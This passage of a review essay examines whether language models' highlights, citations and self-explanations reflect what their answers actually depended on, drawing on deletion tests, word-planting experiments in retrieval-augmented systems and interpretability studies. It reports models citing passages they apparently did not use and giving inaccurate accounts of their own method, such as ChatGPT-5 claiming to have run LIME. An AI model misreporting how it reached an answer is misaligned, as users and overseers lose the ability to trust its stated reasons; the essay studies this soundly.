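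Many highlights can pass this check, and some are trivial. To find a helpful one, Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research into how people explain things. Someone who asks "why this?" usually means "why this and not that?" So the user names the alternative they expected and marks the words they think support it. If the model chooses the alternative when given only those words, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. That addition is the contrastive part of the highlight.

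In one example, a model classified an article about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. Given only the body of the article, it would have classified it as business. Adding any one of three pieces of the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") switched the classification to technology. A developer would learn from this that the headline had changed the classification.

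The laptop buyer could ask, "Why the 14-inch model and not a 16-inch one? I said I edit video." Suppose the assistant recommends the 16-inch model when it receives only the request and "I edit some video", but switches to the 14-inch model once the program adds "up to £800". The buyer would then learn that the budget was enough to outweigh the video editing, which they couldn't have learned from the line "Based on: 'rather small and portable'". This wouldn't show that the budget was the only reason, because the wish for portability might also have been enough.

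Jacovi and Goldberg offered examples of contrastive highlights but no user study. The method also needs a model that behaves sensibly on fragments of a text, so they included randomly shortened texts in the training data.

### Do human highlights make a good target?

An obvious way to fix odd-looking highlights is to train the system on highlights made by people. Whether this could also make its highlights faithful depends on how well human highlights do on the deletion tests.

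In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), Carton, Rathore and Tan ran those tests on human highlights from six datasets. The most accurate of the four kinds of model they tried was RoBERTa, a language model with about 117 million parameters. Removing the human highlights lowered the probability of RoBERTa's prediction by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. So the highlighted words affected the prediction, but other parts of the text often supported it too.

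Annotators caused some of the failures. In one online comment with two insults, they had marked only the first. Removing it lowered the model's probability that the comment was an attack by just 0.001, because the second insult was enough. In another case, the model had to check a claim that an album came out in 1997, and the annotators had marked the date but not the album's title. When the model was given only the marked words, its probability for its original verdict dropped almost to zero.

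Other failures came from the model itself. In one case, the highlighted words were "sits" from one sentence and "laying" from another. A person can see that these contradict each other, but the model couldn't reach its original prediction from them, apparently because it had not learned that contrast.

More accurate models were not more human-like in how they relied on human highlights, either. In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least some simpler models, such as logistic regression. Yet in four of the six, RoBERTa classified texts more accurately from the human highlights alone than from the full text, in some cases after retraining on the highlights. Human highlights can therefore contain strong evidence for the right answer but still poorly reflect what a model used when it had the whole text.

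Chan and colleagues tried to get both qualities at once. UNIREX, their method, trains a classifier together with an extractor, which chooses the words to highlight. Training minimizes a sum of several terms:

total = task errors + a × (poor comprehensiveness) + b × (poor sufficiency) + c × (disagreement with human highlights)

The developer chooses a, b and c. If the extractor is a separate model, the term for human highlights trains only the extractor, and the two deletion terms train only the classifier. The extractor learns to select the words people would highlight, while the classifier learns to depend on whatever words the extractor selects. UNIREX therefore makes the highlights more faithful partly by changing the model to fit them.

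The table gives results for short film reviews. In all four rows, Chan and colleagues trained the classifier to depend on the highlighted words.

| Highlighted words | Agreement with human highlights (100 is perfect) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 45 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Chosen by people | 100 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Chosen by a gradient-based method | 48 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
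| Chosen by the UNIREX extractor | 86 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The human highlights were more faithful than random words but less faithful than the gradient-based highlights. The gradient-based highlights, however, agreed with people hardly more than random words did. UNIREX came close to the human highlights in plausibility and matched the gradient-based method in faithfulness, with accuracy at about 94%. Each figure averages three training runs, and comprehensiveness varied considerably between runs, so the small gaps in that column may be due to chance. The training made a larger difference, as the gradient-based highlights had a comprehensiveness of only 0.12 without it.

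Plausibility and faithfulness are therefore compatible, at least in a small classifier whose developers trained it for both.

### Tuning an assistant on what people like

A company that asks users to rate its "Based on" lines learns only how plausible the lines are. Tuning the lines on those ratings is equivalent to using UNIREX's term for human highlights without its two deletion terms. Suppose the laptop recommendation depends on "up to £800", but buyers prefer lines that quote their wish for something small and portable. If a separate component chooses the quotation, tuning will make it quote that wish more often, while the recommendation still depends on the budget. The lines would then be less faithful even though their ratings had improved.

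A model may need few human highlights to learn to choose words much as people do. UNIREX learned to do so with human highlights for only 0.5% of its training examples.

A select-then-predict design does not guarantee that the highlights support the model's prediction, as one system in Chan and colleagues' comparison suggests. They had also trained this system, A2R, on human highlights. Its highlights agreed well with those of the annotators, but its predictions were often wrong, so it showed good reasons for the right answer next to the wrong answer. When five people tried to guess its verdict on 50 reviews from the highlighted text, they were right only 41% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, compared with 84% for UNIREX's highlights.

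Many assistants already have something like a selector, because they search a user's old chats and answer from the results. If the model writes the search query, it may search for "portable" because it is already likely to recommend a 14-inch laptop. The chat it finds would be in the context and might affect the answer, but the reason for the search would remain hidden. To find that reason, a tester would have to change the conversation before the search and let the assistant search again.

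A company could add deletion tests to the tuning, as UNIREX does. It would then have to choose between adjusting the quoted line, which would sometimes show buyers a reason they don't like, and adjusting the assistant, as UNIREX adjusts its classifier. Adjusting the assistant would make its recommendation depend more on the words buyers like to see quoted, even if the budget was the better reason.

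## When a language model cites passages itself, did it use them?

Wallat and colleagues describe four ways a model can arrive at its answer and citation for the question about Germany's capital. In all four, the model has learned in training that the capital is Berlin, receives two documents, and answers "Berlin".

| Where the answer came from | What the model cites | Does the cited document support the answer? | Did it influence the answer? |
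| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A document that names Berlin as the capital | That document | Yes | Yes |
| A document saying that Bonn is no longer the capital | That document | No | Yes |
| The model's weights | A document that names Berlin as the capital | Yes | No |
| The model's weights, because the documents wrongly name Bonn | A document about Bonn | No | No |

A reader who opens a cited document about Bonn will see that it doesn't name Berlin, but reading the document won't reveal post-rationalization (the third row).

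### Planting the answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues suspected that a model that post-rationalizes might look for a passage containing the same words as its answer. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, each with five short Wikipedia passages.

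In one example, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put that passage into the context with the others, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

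They did this with three kinds of passage: random ones like the Nixon passage, passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and passages it had cited for a different statement. They discarded every case where the new answer no longer contained the original words, because that left no matching statement whose citations they could compare.

| Passage that received the planted words | Cases | Cases left after discarding | Model cited the altered passage for the statement |
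| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited (273 of 476) in the condition where this happened most often. It is not a share of the citations the model writes when nobody has tampered with its documents. The paper's conclusion describes it more accurately, as a share of insertions, but later papers have repeated the broader version. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that up to 57% of citations "in current attributed RAG systems" are post-rationalized, although the experiment covered only one RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) system, meaning one that answers from retrieved passages.

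The percentage also depends on discarding some cases. The model repeated the statement and cited the altered passage in 39% of all 702 cases.

A misplaced citation doesn't make the others beside it unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations, and it may well have relied on those passages. Even before anyone planted words, Command R+ cited many documents, averaging three per statement.

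The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from the model's weights. Wallat and colleagues asked the questions in the 273 cases again with only the altered passage in the context, to make sure that it didn't contain the answer. The model produced the original words in just 57 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it had originally cited for the statement. If the model had been answering from its weights, we would expect it to give the same answer whichever passages it had. It may have declined to answer because it was trained to rely on documents, and the researchers also point to the general instability of generated text. But the result fits at least as well with a model that found the answer in one passage and then also cited another that contained the same words.

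The unusual way Command R+ writes answers may encourage this. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with citations. In 522 of 1,430 answers, it cited fewer documents than it had selected, so even its own selection didn't reliably predict its citations. A model that writes only one version of its answer, with citations included, might behave differently.

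The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead this model to cite a passage, especially if the passage is on the right topic. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control, they also ran the model on the same context without the planted words to see how often it would have cited the passage anyway.

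The control can make a large difference. The researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When they counted any citation of those passages, the rate was 79 to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because they had picked passages the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, as Wallat and colleagues had done, the rate was 11 to 20%.

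Their main results are for retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the statement. Planting four words made the model cite the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 2.9% on a fourth set, which used other web pages. The control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and the model repeats its original answer because the researchers set it to always choose the most probable token.

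In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

This is stronger evidence of a bad citation than the *Rocky* example, because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the good source to cite the bad one. The rule may also explain part of the gap between their 14% and the earlier 57%, since Command R+ could add a citation without dropping another.

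They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. But that figure is the share of citations they could move by planting four words. Before they planted the words, the model may have relied on the passage about Ledger and cited it for that reason. A citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful, if the model cited the passage because it was the best match but never used it. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

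Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading. They had told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words of its answer, so the model could be said to have followed instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading applies.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more reliably than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points.

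Whether a model cites a document can depend on its layout as well as its content. *CITECHOICE* (2026) compared 113 documents written as ordinary prose with versions that had the same words in the same order, formatted as a bulleted list. The change in format changed citation credit by an estimated 6.7 percentage points. The citations may still have been faithful, since a list may also make it easier for the model to extract the information.

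### Changing or removing what the passage says

Planting words shows what attracts citations. Changing the information in the passages tests more directly whether an answer came from them. Wallat and colleagues proposed this as a condition for a faithful citation but did not test it, because they thought doing so required a better understanding of the model's inner workings.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a version of the test that needs only the model's answers. Suppose the passages and the model's answer both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The tester changes the year to 1947 throughout the passages, including their titles, and asks again. The model used the context if it now answers 1947, and relied on its weights if it still answers 1932. The tester discards the case if the model gives both years or neither, and leaves out questions that already contain the year.

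This is a much better test of where a fact came from, but the false value creates a conflict with what the model learned in training. A model might have taken 1932 from the passage the first time and then rejected 1947 because of that conflict, in which case the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to the weights. The method also edits all the passages at once, so it can distinguish the context from the weights but can't show whether the model relied on the particular passage it cited.

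To check whether a model used a passage it cited, a tester has to remove that passage alone, as in the ablation test described earlier. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports one worked example with Qwen2.5-3B, a still smaller model. The model received ten documents and was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the documents it cited hardly changed its output, while removing several uncited ones changed it more. Faizan and Alharthi call this a "citation-influence gap". However, their threshold for an influential document is normally the median score among the ten, so about half the documents count as influential whatever the model does. The score also rises when the model only rewords its answer or changes its citations. They did not run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions because each question would have taken about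 11 runs of the model, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

### Inside a model as it cites

All these tests compare inputs with outputs. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at the computation in between. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and the irrelevant one could be a similar sentence about another country. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

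Once the model has written "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", it can either open a bracket for the citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, by subtracting the score it gave the full stop from the score it gave the bracket. They then copied activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token, from one run into the other. This shows which parts of the model carry the difference between citing and not citing. They expressed each result as

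score = (D after the swap − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

where D is the preference for the bracket. Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If one copies part of the irrelevant run into the relevant run and D falls from 4 to −1, the score is (−1 + 4) / (4 + 4), or about 0.38. The swap has removed about 62% of the citing behaviour.

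The decision began with a match between names. In its first layer, the model processed "Uganda" in the document and passed the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model had apparently marked the country as one the document mentioned.

Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting a single attention head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour. But in the run with the irrelevant document, no single head restored much of it, with typical gains of 10 to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model cites only when several conditions are met, so preventing a citation is easier than causing one.

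They also looked at the model's state at the answer word, "Kampala". If the model cites a document because it took the answer from it, we would expect this state to be decisive for the citation, but it was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that the model may use a rule of thumb to decide whether to cite, in parallel with producing the answer.

The evidence that answering and citing are separate processes is weaker than the evidence for name matching. The paper reports that signals from earlier layers come together at the final token of the answer, which seems to conflict with the claim that the answer word matters little. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing.

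They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying the components' output by 1.2 restored over 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. When it had cited an irrelevant document, multiplying the output of the components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 such citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

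This confirms that the components control citing. Adjusting them doesn't make the citations more faithful, because it mostly changes how likely the model is to cite. Across the whole set of questions, turning the components up produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones.

The same adjustment helped little on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Van Dort and Heuss counted a citation as strictly correct only if the model cited all the necessary documents and no others. The model did this on 0.1% of the 6,808 questions before the adjustment and 2.4% after. Some answers named their source in words, such as "from Document 1", and did not count, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

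On HotpotQA, strengthening the citing components also raised the share of correct answers, from 0.55 to 0.64. At least some of these components therefore seem to help the model use the documents as well as cite them.

Matching names was also a good way to find relevant documents in this experiment, because every document that mentioned Uganda gave its capital. A document about Uganda's lakes would be a better test, because it matches the name but doesn't contain the answer. If the model cited that document, its citation would be wrong as well as unfaithful. The findings come from short factual questions, and the analysis of the components used only questions with a single sentence template. Citation may work differently in much larger models.

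If an assistant worked this way, it could cite the laptop buyer's printer chat from the earlier example just because the chat contained the word "laptop".

### Asking a model which words mattered

Citations usually point to whole passages, but researchers have also asked models which words of the input mattered, then checked the answers by removing or changing those words. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that the words models named were generally less faithful than those picked by attribution methods, which calculate each word's influence. However, the models' choices agreed better with the words people had marked. This is what we would expect if models name the words that make a good reason.

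Newer models have the same weakness. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might describe a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. The model had to answer yes or no, score how much each field or word had contributed to the decision, and propose a change to the records that would reverse its answer.

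To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of the fields or words, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model still did the task. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply early on. The researchers measured this by the area under the performance curve, where a smaller area means more faithful scores. The models' own scores for fields gave areas between 0.15 and 0.32, while two methods that calculate scores by altering the input and rerunning the model gave areas below 0.1. Results for single words were similar.

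Like LIME in the *ERASER* comparison, these methods had an advantage because they work much like the test. There is also no random baseline to compare with the models' own scores.

The proposed changes are easier to interpret, because each is a checkable prediction about the model's own behavior. When the researchers made the changes to fields that the models had proposed and asked again, the answer reversed in 63 to 81% of cases. The predictions were usually right, but a user who relied on them would have been misled in 19 to 37% of cases.

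The scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the rankings of fields from different prompts mostly had correlations between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means identical order. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation was about 0.6. The rankings would probably vary less if they reflected a stable fact about how the model made its decision. However, a different prompt may also change how a model decides, so different explanations could each be accurate.

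Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had arrived at the scores. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". It can't have run LIME while writing a single answer, because LIME requires many separate runs of the model. Claude described a simpler rule, comparing the records field by field, and said that it had not carried out LIME in full. Llama's account varied from one record to the next.

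Some researchers object to judging such explanations by removal at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output, so a change after removal doesn't prove that the removed words mattered. Comparing the removal with a harmless edit of the same size, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would address much of this objection. The paper also notes that asking a model to explain its decision may influence the decision. An assistant told to quote the user's wishes might therefore give them more weight than it otherwise would, which would make its quotations more faithful.

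*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) controlled for random variation. It removed one news article at a time from 354 forecasting questions and compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in its written reasoning. Across 1,303 removals, the two were only weakly correlated (0.215), so how much the reasoning changed was a poor guide to how much the article had mattered.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of models' own explanations. It tested whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will respond to a slightly changed question. Explanations from every model tested helped, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without an explanation.

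In the same paper, one model explained its answer to a dilemma about whether to swerve for pedestrians, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation for the same question was similarly misleading.

These results are compatible with the poor scores in the database task, because an explanation can reveal the general consideration a model follows without ranking the individual words correctly. If an assistant explains that it chose a laptop because the buyer wanted something portable, a reader might correctly predict that a buyer who never leaves the desk would get a different one. The explanation would be useful even if the assistant quoted "rather small and portable" but had actually picked up the preference from "I travel a lot for work".

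### When the answer cannot come from training

Most of the citation experiments above used public facts, many from Wikipedia, that a model may know without reading any documents. Post-rationalization is less likely with a user's private wishes, because the model's weights are very unlikely to contain them. If an assistant writes "this is within your £800 budget", it either got the figure from the context or guessed it.

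How much a citation shows about what the model used depends on the kind of answer. If the answer repeats a private fact, such as the license plate that Gemini found in a photo, it could hardly have come from anywhere but the input. A recommendation may not depend on the cited passage, because the assistant might suggest the same 14-inch laptop to almost anyone and then quote whichever of the user's stated preferences fits.

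Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often assistants post-rationalize when they cite users' own preferences. Among the few results that come close, Khan and Bhuyan's rate of 2.9% on web pages, against 9 to 15% on Wikipedia, would fit the idea that models post-rationalize less when they know less in advance. But the answers about web pages were also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference mattered. Their test also shows only whether planted words attract a citation, not whether the model knew the answer.

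Teofili and colleagues included records of invented books and invented car parts, which could not have been in the models' training data. They found that the models' own accounts were less faithful than the calculated ones, and they report no exception for these records. This suggests that unfamiliar data isn't enough to make a model's account reliable. Even when a book is invented, the model can use general knowledge about books to name the fields that ought to matter, such as the title.

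Research on recommender systems comes closest to the laptop case. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) replaced one place in a person's visit history with a place someone else had visited, then generated a new prediction and explanation. When the prediction changed a lot, the explanation usually did too, with a correlation of 0.798. This is encouraging, but the new place could have affected the prediction and the explanation differently, so the explanation might still have given the wrong reason. *CALMRec* (2026) goes further by proposing a recommender that stores memories of its users and rejects an explanation if deleting the cited memories doesn't lower the recommendation's score.

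Researchers could run a similar check on an assistant by inventing several hundred buyers, giving each a random set of wishes, and having the assistant recommend a laptop to each buyer and cite the wish behind its choice. They could then delete the cited wish, along with any other remark that implies it, and see how often the assistant still recommends the same laptop. Because the wishes are random, any laptop the assistant recommends to nearly everyone would stand out as its default.

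## When do the shown utterances differ from those the answer depended on?

An assistant may or may not show an utterance as a reason for its answer, and the answer may or may not depend on that utterance, which gives four combinations. Faizan and Alharthi sort documents the same way in ProvenAI, their system for tracing the sources of an answer. The last column gives their counts for the ten documents in their worked example, the question about whether two filmmakers had the same nationality.

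| | In the laptop conversation | ProvenAI's label | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown and used | The line quotes "up to £800", and without these words the assistant recommends a dearer laptop. | Used | 1 |
| Shown but unused | The line quotes "rather small and portable", but the assistant recommends the same laptop without these words. | Hallucinated citation | 1 |
| Used but not shown | "I edit some video" changes the recommendation, but the line doesn't quote it. | Uncited influential | 7 |
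| Neither | "Thanks!" has no effect, and the line doesn't quote it. | Low influence | 1 |

One of the two cited documents had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. But this is a single case with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the median threshold mentioned earlier counts about half the documents as influential, however small their effects.

The scores are also odd. ProvenAI removes a document, has the model answer again, and computes

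influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

where each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The ten scores averaged 0.97, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. The "weak" citation was weak only next to documents whose removal changed almost everything. When removing any document at all changes most of the output, the model may simply be wording its answer differently each time.

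The four categories are more useful than the example. The utterances an assistant shows can differ from those its answer depended on under several conditions, and the evidence for some of these conditions is much better than for others.

### Two remarks with the same information

The deletion tests showed that "I travel a lot for work" and "rather small and portable" can stand in for each other, so an explanation that quotes only the second leaves out something the answer depended on just as much. The explanation isn't false, but it could mislead a buyer who withdraws the quoted wish and expects a different laptop, because the remark about travel would keep the recommendation the same.

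A detail as trivial as formatting can affect which of two equivalent passages a model cites. *CITECHOICE* had GPT-5.4 research everyday questions on the web, then looked for pairs of pages that supported the same fact. In one pair, two pages from the same publisher gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. The model cited the first page in every replay. It never cited the second when it was in plain prose, but cited it three or four times per answer when it had headings and lists.

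Chance can also affect what an assistant cites. In a rerun of 30 unchanged cases, about 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed. If an assistant's choice of quotations varied in the same way, the buyer might see the remark about travel one day and the wish for portability the next, under the same recommendation.

Both parts of this condition are well supported for documents. Yuan and colleagues showed that copies of a fact can substitute for each other, and *CITECHOICE* shows that credit moves between equivalent sources. There is little reason to doubt that the same happens with two remarks by one user, but this is an inference.

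### An answer that needed neither remark

If the assistant recommends the 14-inch laptop by default to anyone with £800, the quoted remark "rather small and portable" is shown but unused, and the remark about travel is neither shown nor used. Removing both remarks would then leave the recommendation unchanged, whereas it would change if the assistant had relied on them and either one alone was enough to produce it.

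The experiments on post-rationalization make this condition likely, but they concern facts, not preferences. There is also a hint of it in real chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' messages to chatbots. About 36% of the messages after the first could be answered from the current message alone. If an assistant quotes an earlier remark to explain such an answer, it is citing something it didn't need.

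But a model can use an utterance it doesn't need. Huang and colleagues also gave models shortened histories and found that the answers were often no worse. They compared the quality of the answers but not their content, so an equally good answer might still have recommended a different laptop. This condition therefore remains an inference for users' own preferences.

### A remark that steered the search

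The buyer mentions work trips, so the assistant searches the web for "business laptops for travel" and answers from a review that praises a certain 14-inch model. When a model writes its own search query, deleting a remark that shaped the query reveals the remark's effect only if the model then searches again.

An interface that lists only the review therefore shows something the assistant used in its answer, but leaves out the remark that led the assistant to that review. The buyer can't see that a passing comment about work trips determined which laptops the assistant read about.

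Handa and Azad (2026) show in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* how much the wording of a conversation affects a search. They split 750 questions, each requiring several documents, into clues that a simulated user could reveal one at a time. To isolate the effect of wording, they also put all the clues for a question into a single message as a list. The list contained the same information as the original question, but the searches found less. On average, the share of the necessary passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 56.7% to 49.2%. For BM25, which matches keywords, it fell from 45.6% to 18.6%.

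The loss depended on the search method. HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in a question, found slightly more passages with the list than with the original question.

Handa and Azad reworded whole questions and did not remove single remarks. But in one of their set-ups, the search query consisted of everything the user had written so far, so it included every remark. Users' wording has been documented to change what the model receives. It is a small further inference that a single remark can decide a recommendation in this way without being shown beside it.

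### The assistant's own earlier words

After the first few messages, the assistant might write, "So you need a light 14-inch laptop for editing on the road," although the buyer never mentioned 14 inches. If the later recommendation depends on this sentence and the explanation quotes only the buyer's "rather small and portable," the reader can see where the idea came from but not where the assistant added a screen size.

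Attribution methods can make the opposite mistake and stop at the assistant's sentence. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The assistant told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This claim depended on the health reason the customer had given five turns earlier and on an insurance record the assistant had looked up. A method that scored the whole transcript in one pass instead pointed to the immediately preceding turn, which only confirmed the cancellation.

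The paper's own method, Tokengeist, repeats the scoring. It finds the turns that matter most for the claim. If one of them is the assistant's, it finds which turns mattered for that one, and continues until it reaches words from the user or the system's instructions. On customer-service dialogues from airlines and shops, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two ways of reading attention weights.

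Language models produced the correct answers for this test by tracing where each piece of information came from. The figures therefore measure how well a method recovers the path the information took, not whether the final claim would have changed without that information. The dialogues also involved many tool calls, and results may differ for ordinary chats.

There is stronger evidence that a model's own words affect what it writes next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it, so that two versions of the conversation differed in a single token, and measured

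coupling = log-odds of "yes" to question 2 after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" to question 2 after "No"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The first answer raised or lowered the log-odds of the second, depending on how the two questions were related. A coupling of zero would mean that the first answer had no effect. Armstrong traced the effect to a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it.

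These shifts in probability need not reverse an answer, but they occur even though no one in the conversation asked the model to be consistent. If the laptop assistant has said that 14 inches is enough for video editing, that answer may make it more likely to favour a 14-inch laptop later, and quoting the buyer's messages cannot show this influence.

Two studies measured the consequences in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real chats. It found an assumption, error or habit carried over from an earlier reply in 14.3% of them. In the 96 cases of the three most common kinds, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the carried-over errors disappeared every time. Some might have disappeared in any fresh answer, but it is very unlikely that all of them would have.

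*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an ablation test for the assistant's side of a conversation. The researchers replaced one of the assistant's replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model write its later replies again. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, replacing at least one reply improved the final result.

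However, most single replacements changed nothing, and because there were about six replies to try per conversation, some of the improvements may be due to chance. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, so the effect isn't confined to old or small models. This condition has the best evidence from actual dialogue, but how often an assistant's displayed sources leave out its own replies is still inferred.

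### Remarks the model ignored or misread

A remark can be in the context without affecting the answer. If the buyer writes "I edit some video" and the assistant picks a laptop that is far too slow, it may have ignored the remark. If it did, an explanation that quotes the remark shows something the assistant didn't use. This is worse than no explanation, because it leads the buyer to believe that the assistant took video editing into account.

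An assistant that misreads a remark still uses it. If it takes "some video" to mean professional film work and recommends a heavy workstation, the recommendation depends on that remark, and quoting it helps the buyer, as with the misread budget earlier.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models can handle information badly when it arrives in pieces. They split tasks into small parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per message. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user would first ask "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and give the numbers later.

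Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the model got the task in parts over several messages than when it got the full task in one message. When the same parts were listed in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so dividing the task into parts explains little of the loss.

Most of the decline came from inconsistency. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The same four remarks in a "Based on" line could therefore shape the recommendation in one run but not in the next.

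Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details, answered too early, and then kept relying on the guesses. In code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth.

Laban and colleagues also found that models may be most likely to overlook remarks in the middle of a conversation. In one task, the simulated user supplied new documents with every message, and the model updated a summary that cited them. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents, but only 8% each were to those from the second and third messages. Laban and colleagues took this as a sign of which documents the models focused on. But the models wrote the citations themselves and may have used documents they didn't cite.

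Later work finds smaller but persistent losses:

- In Handa and Azad's conversations with a search system, scores fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma 4 lost only 0.7.
- In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.
- In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The paper warns that its automatic judge can't see the results of earlier tool use, which may distort the scores for later requests.

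A lower score doesn't show that a model ignored anything. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute lower scores to models misunderstanding the user. When they added a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, scores fell considerably less.

When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which the searches had found every necessary passage, the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower than the single questions. Missing passages can't explain that gap, because the model had the information but failed to put it together. Neither they nor Laban and colleagues removed individual remarks to see which ones had no effect. Models are known to mishandle what users tell them over several messages, but without that test, whether a given remark was ignored or misread is usually a guess.

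An answer can also depend on an outdated remark that the explanation doesn't show. Suppose the buyer first writes "up to £800" and later "actually, I can go up to £1,000". Both remarks stay in the context, so the old limit may still lead the assistant to recommend something cheaper, even if the explanation quotes only the new one. To deal with outdated remarks, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program, described in *Mutable Transcripts*, that lets users rewrite earlier messages. In their examples of ordinary chats with a correction, about 71% of the text was obsolete, but they didn't measure how much it influenced the answers.

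### Opinions and tone

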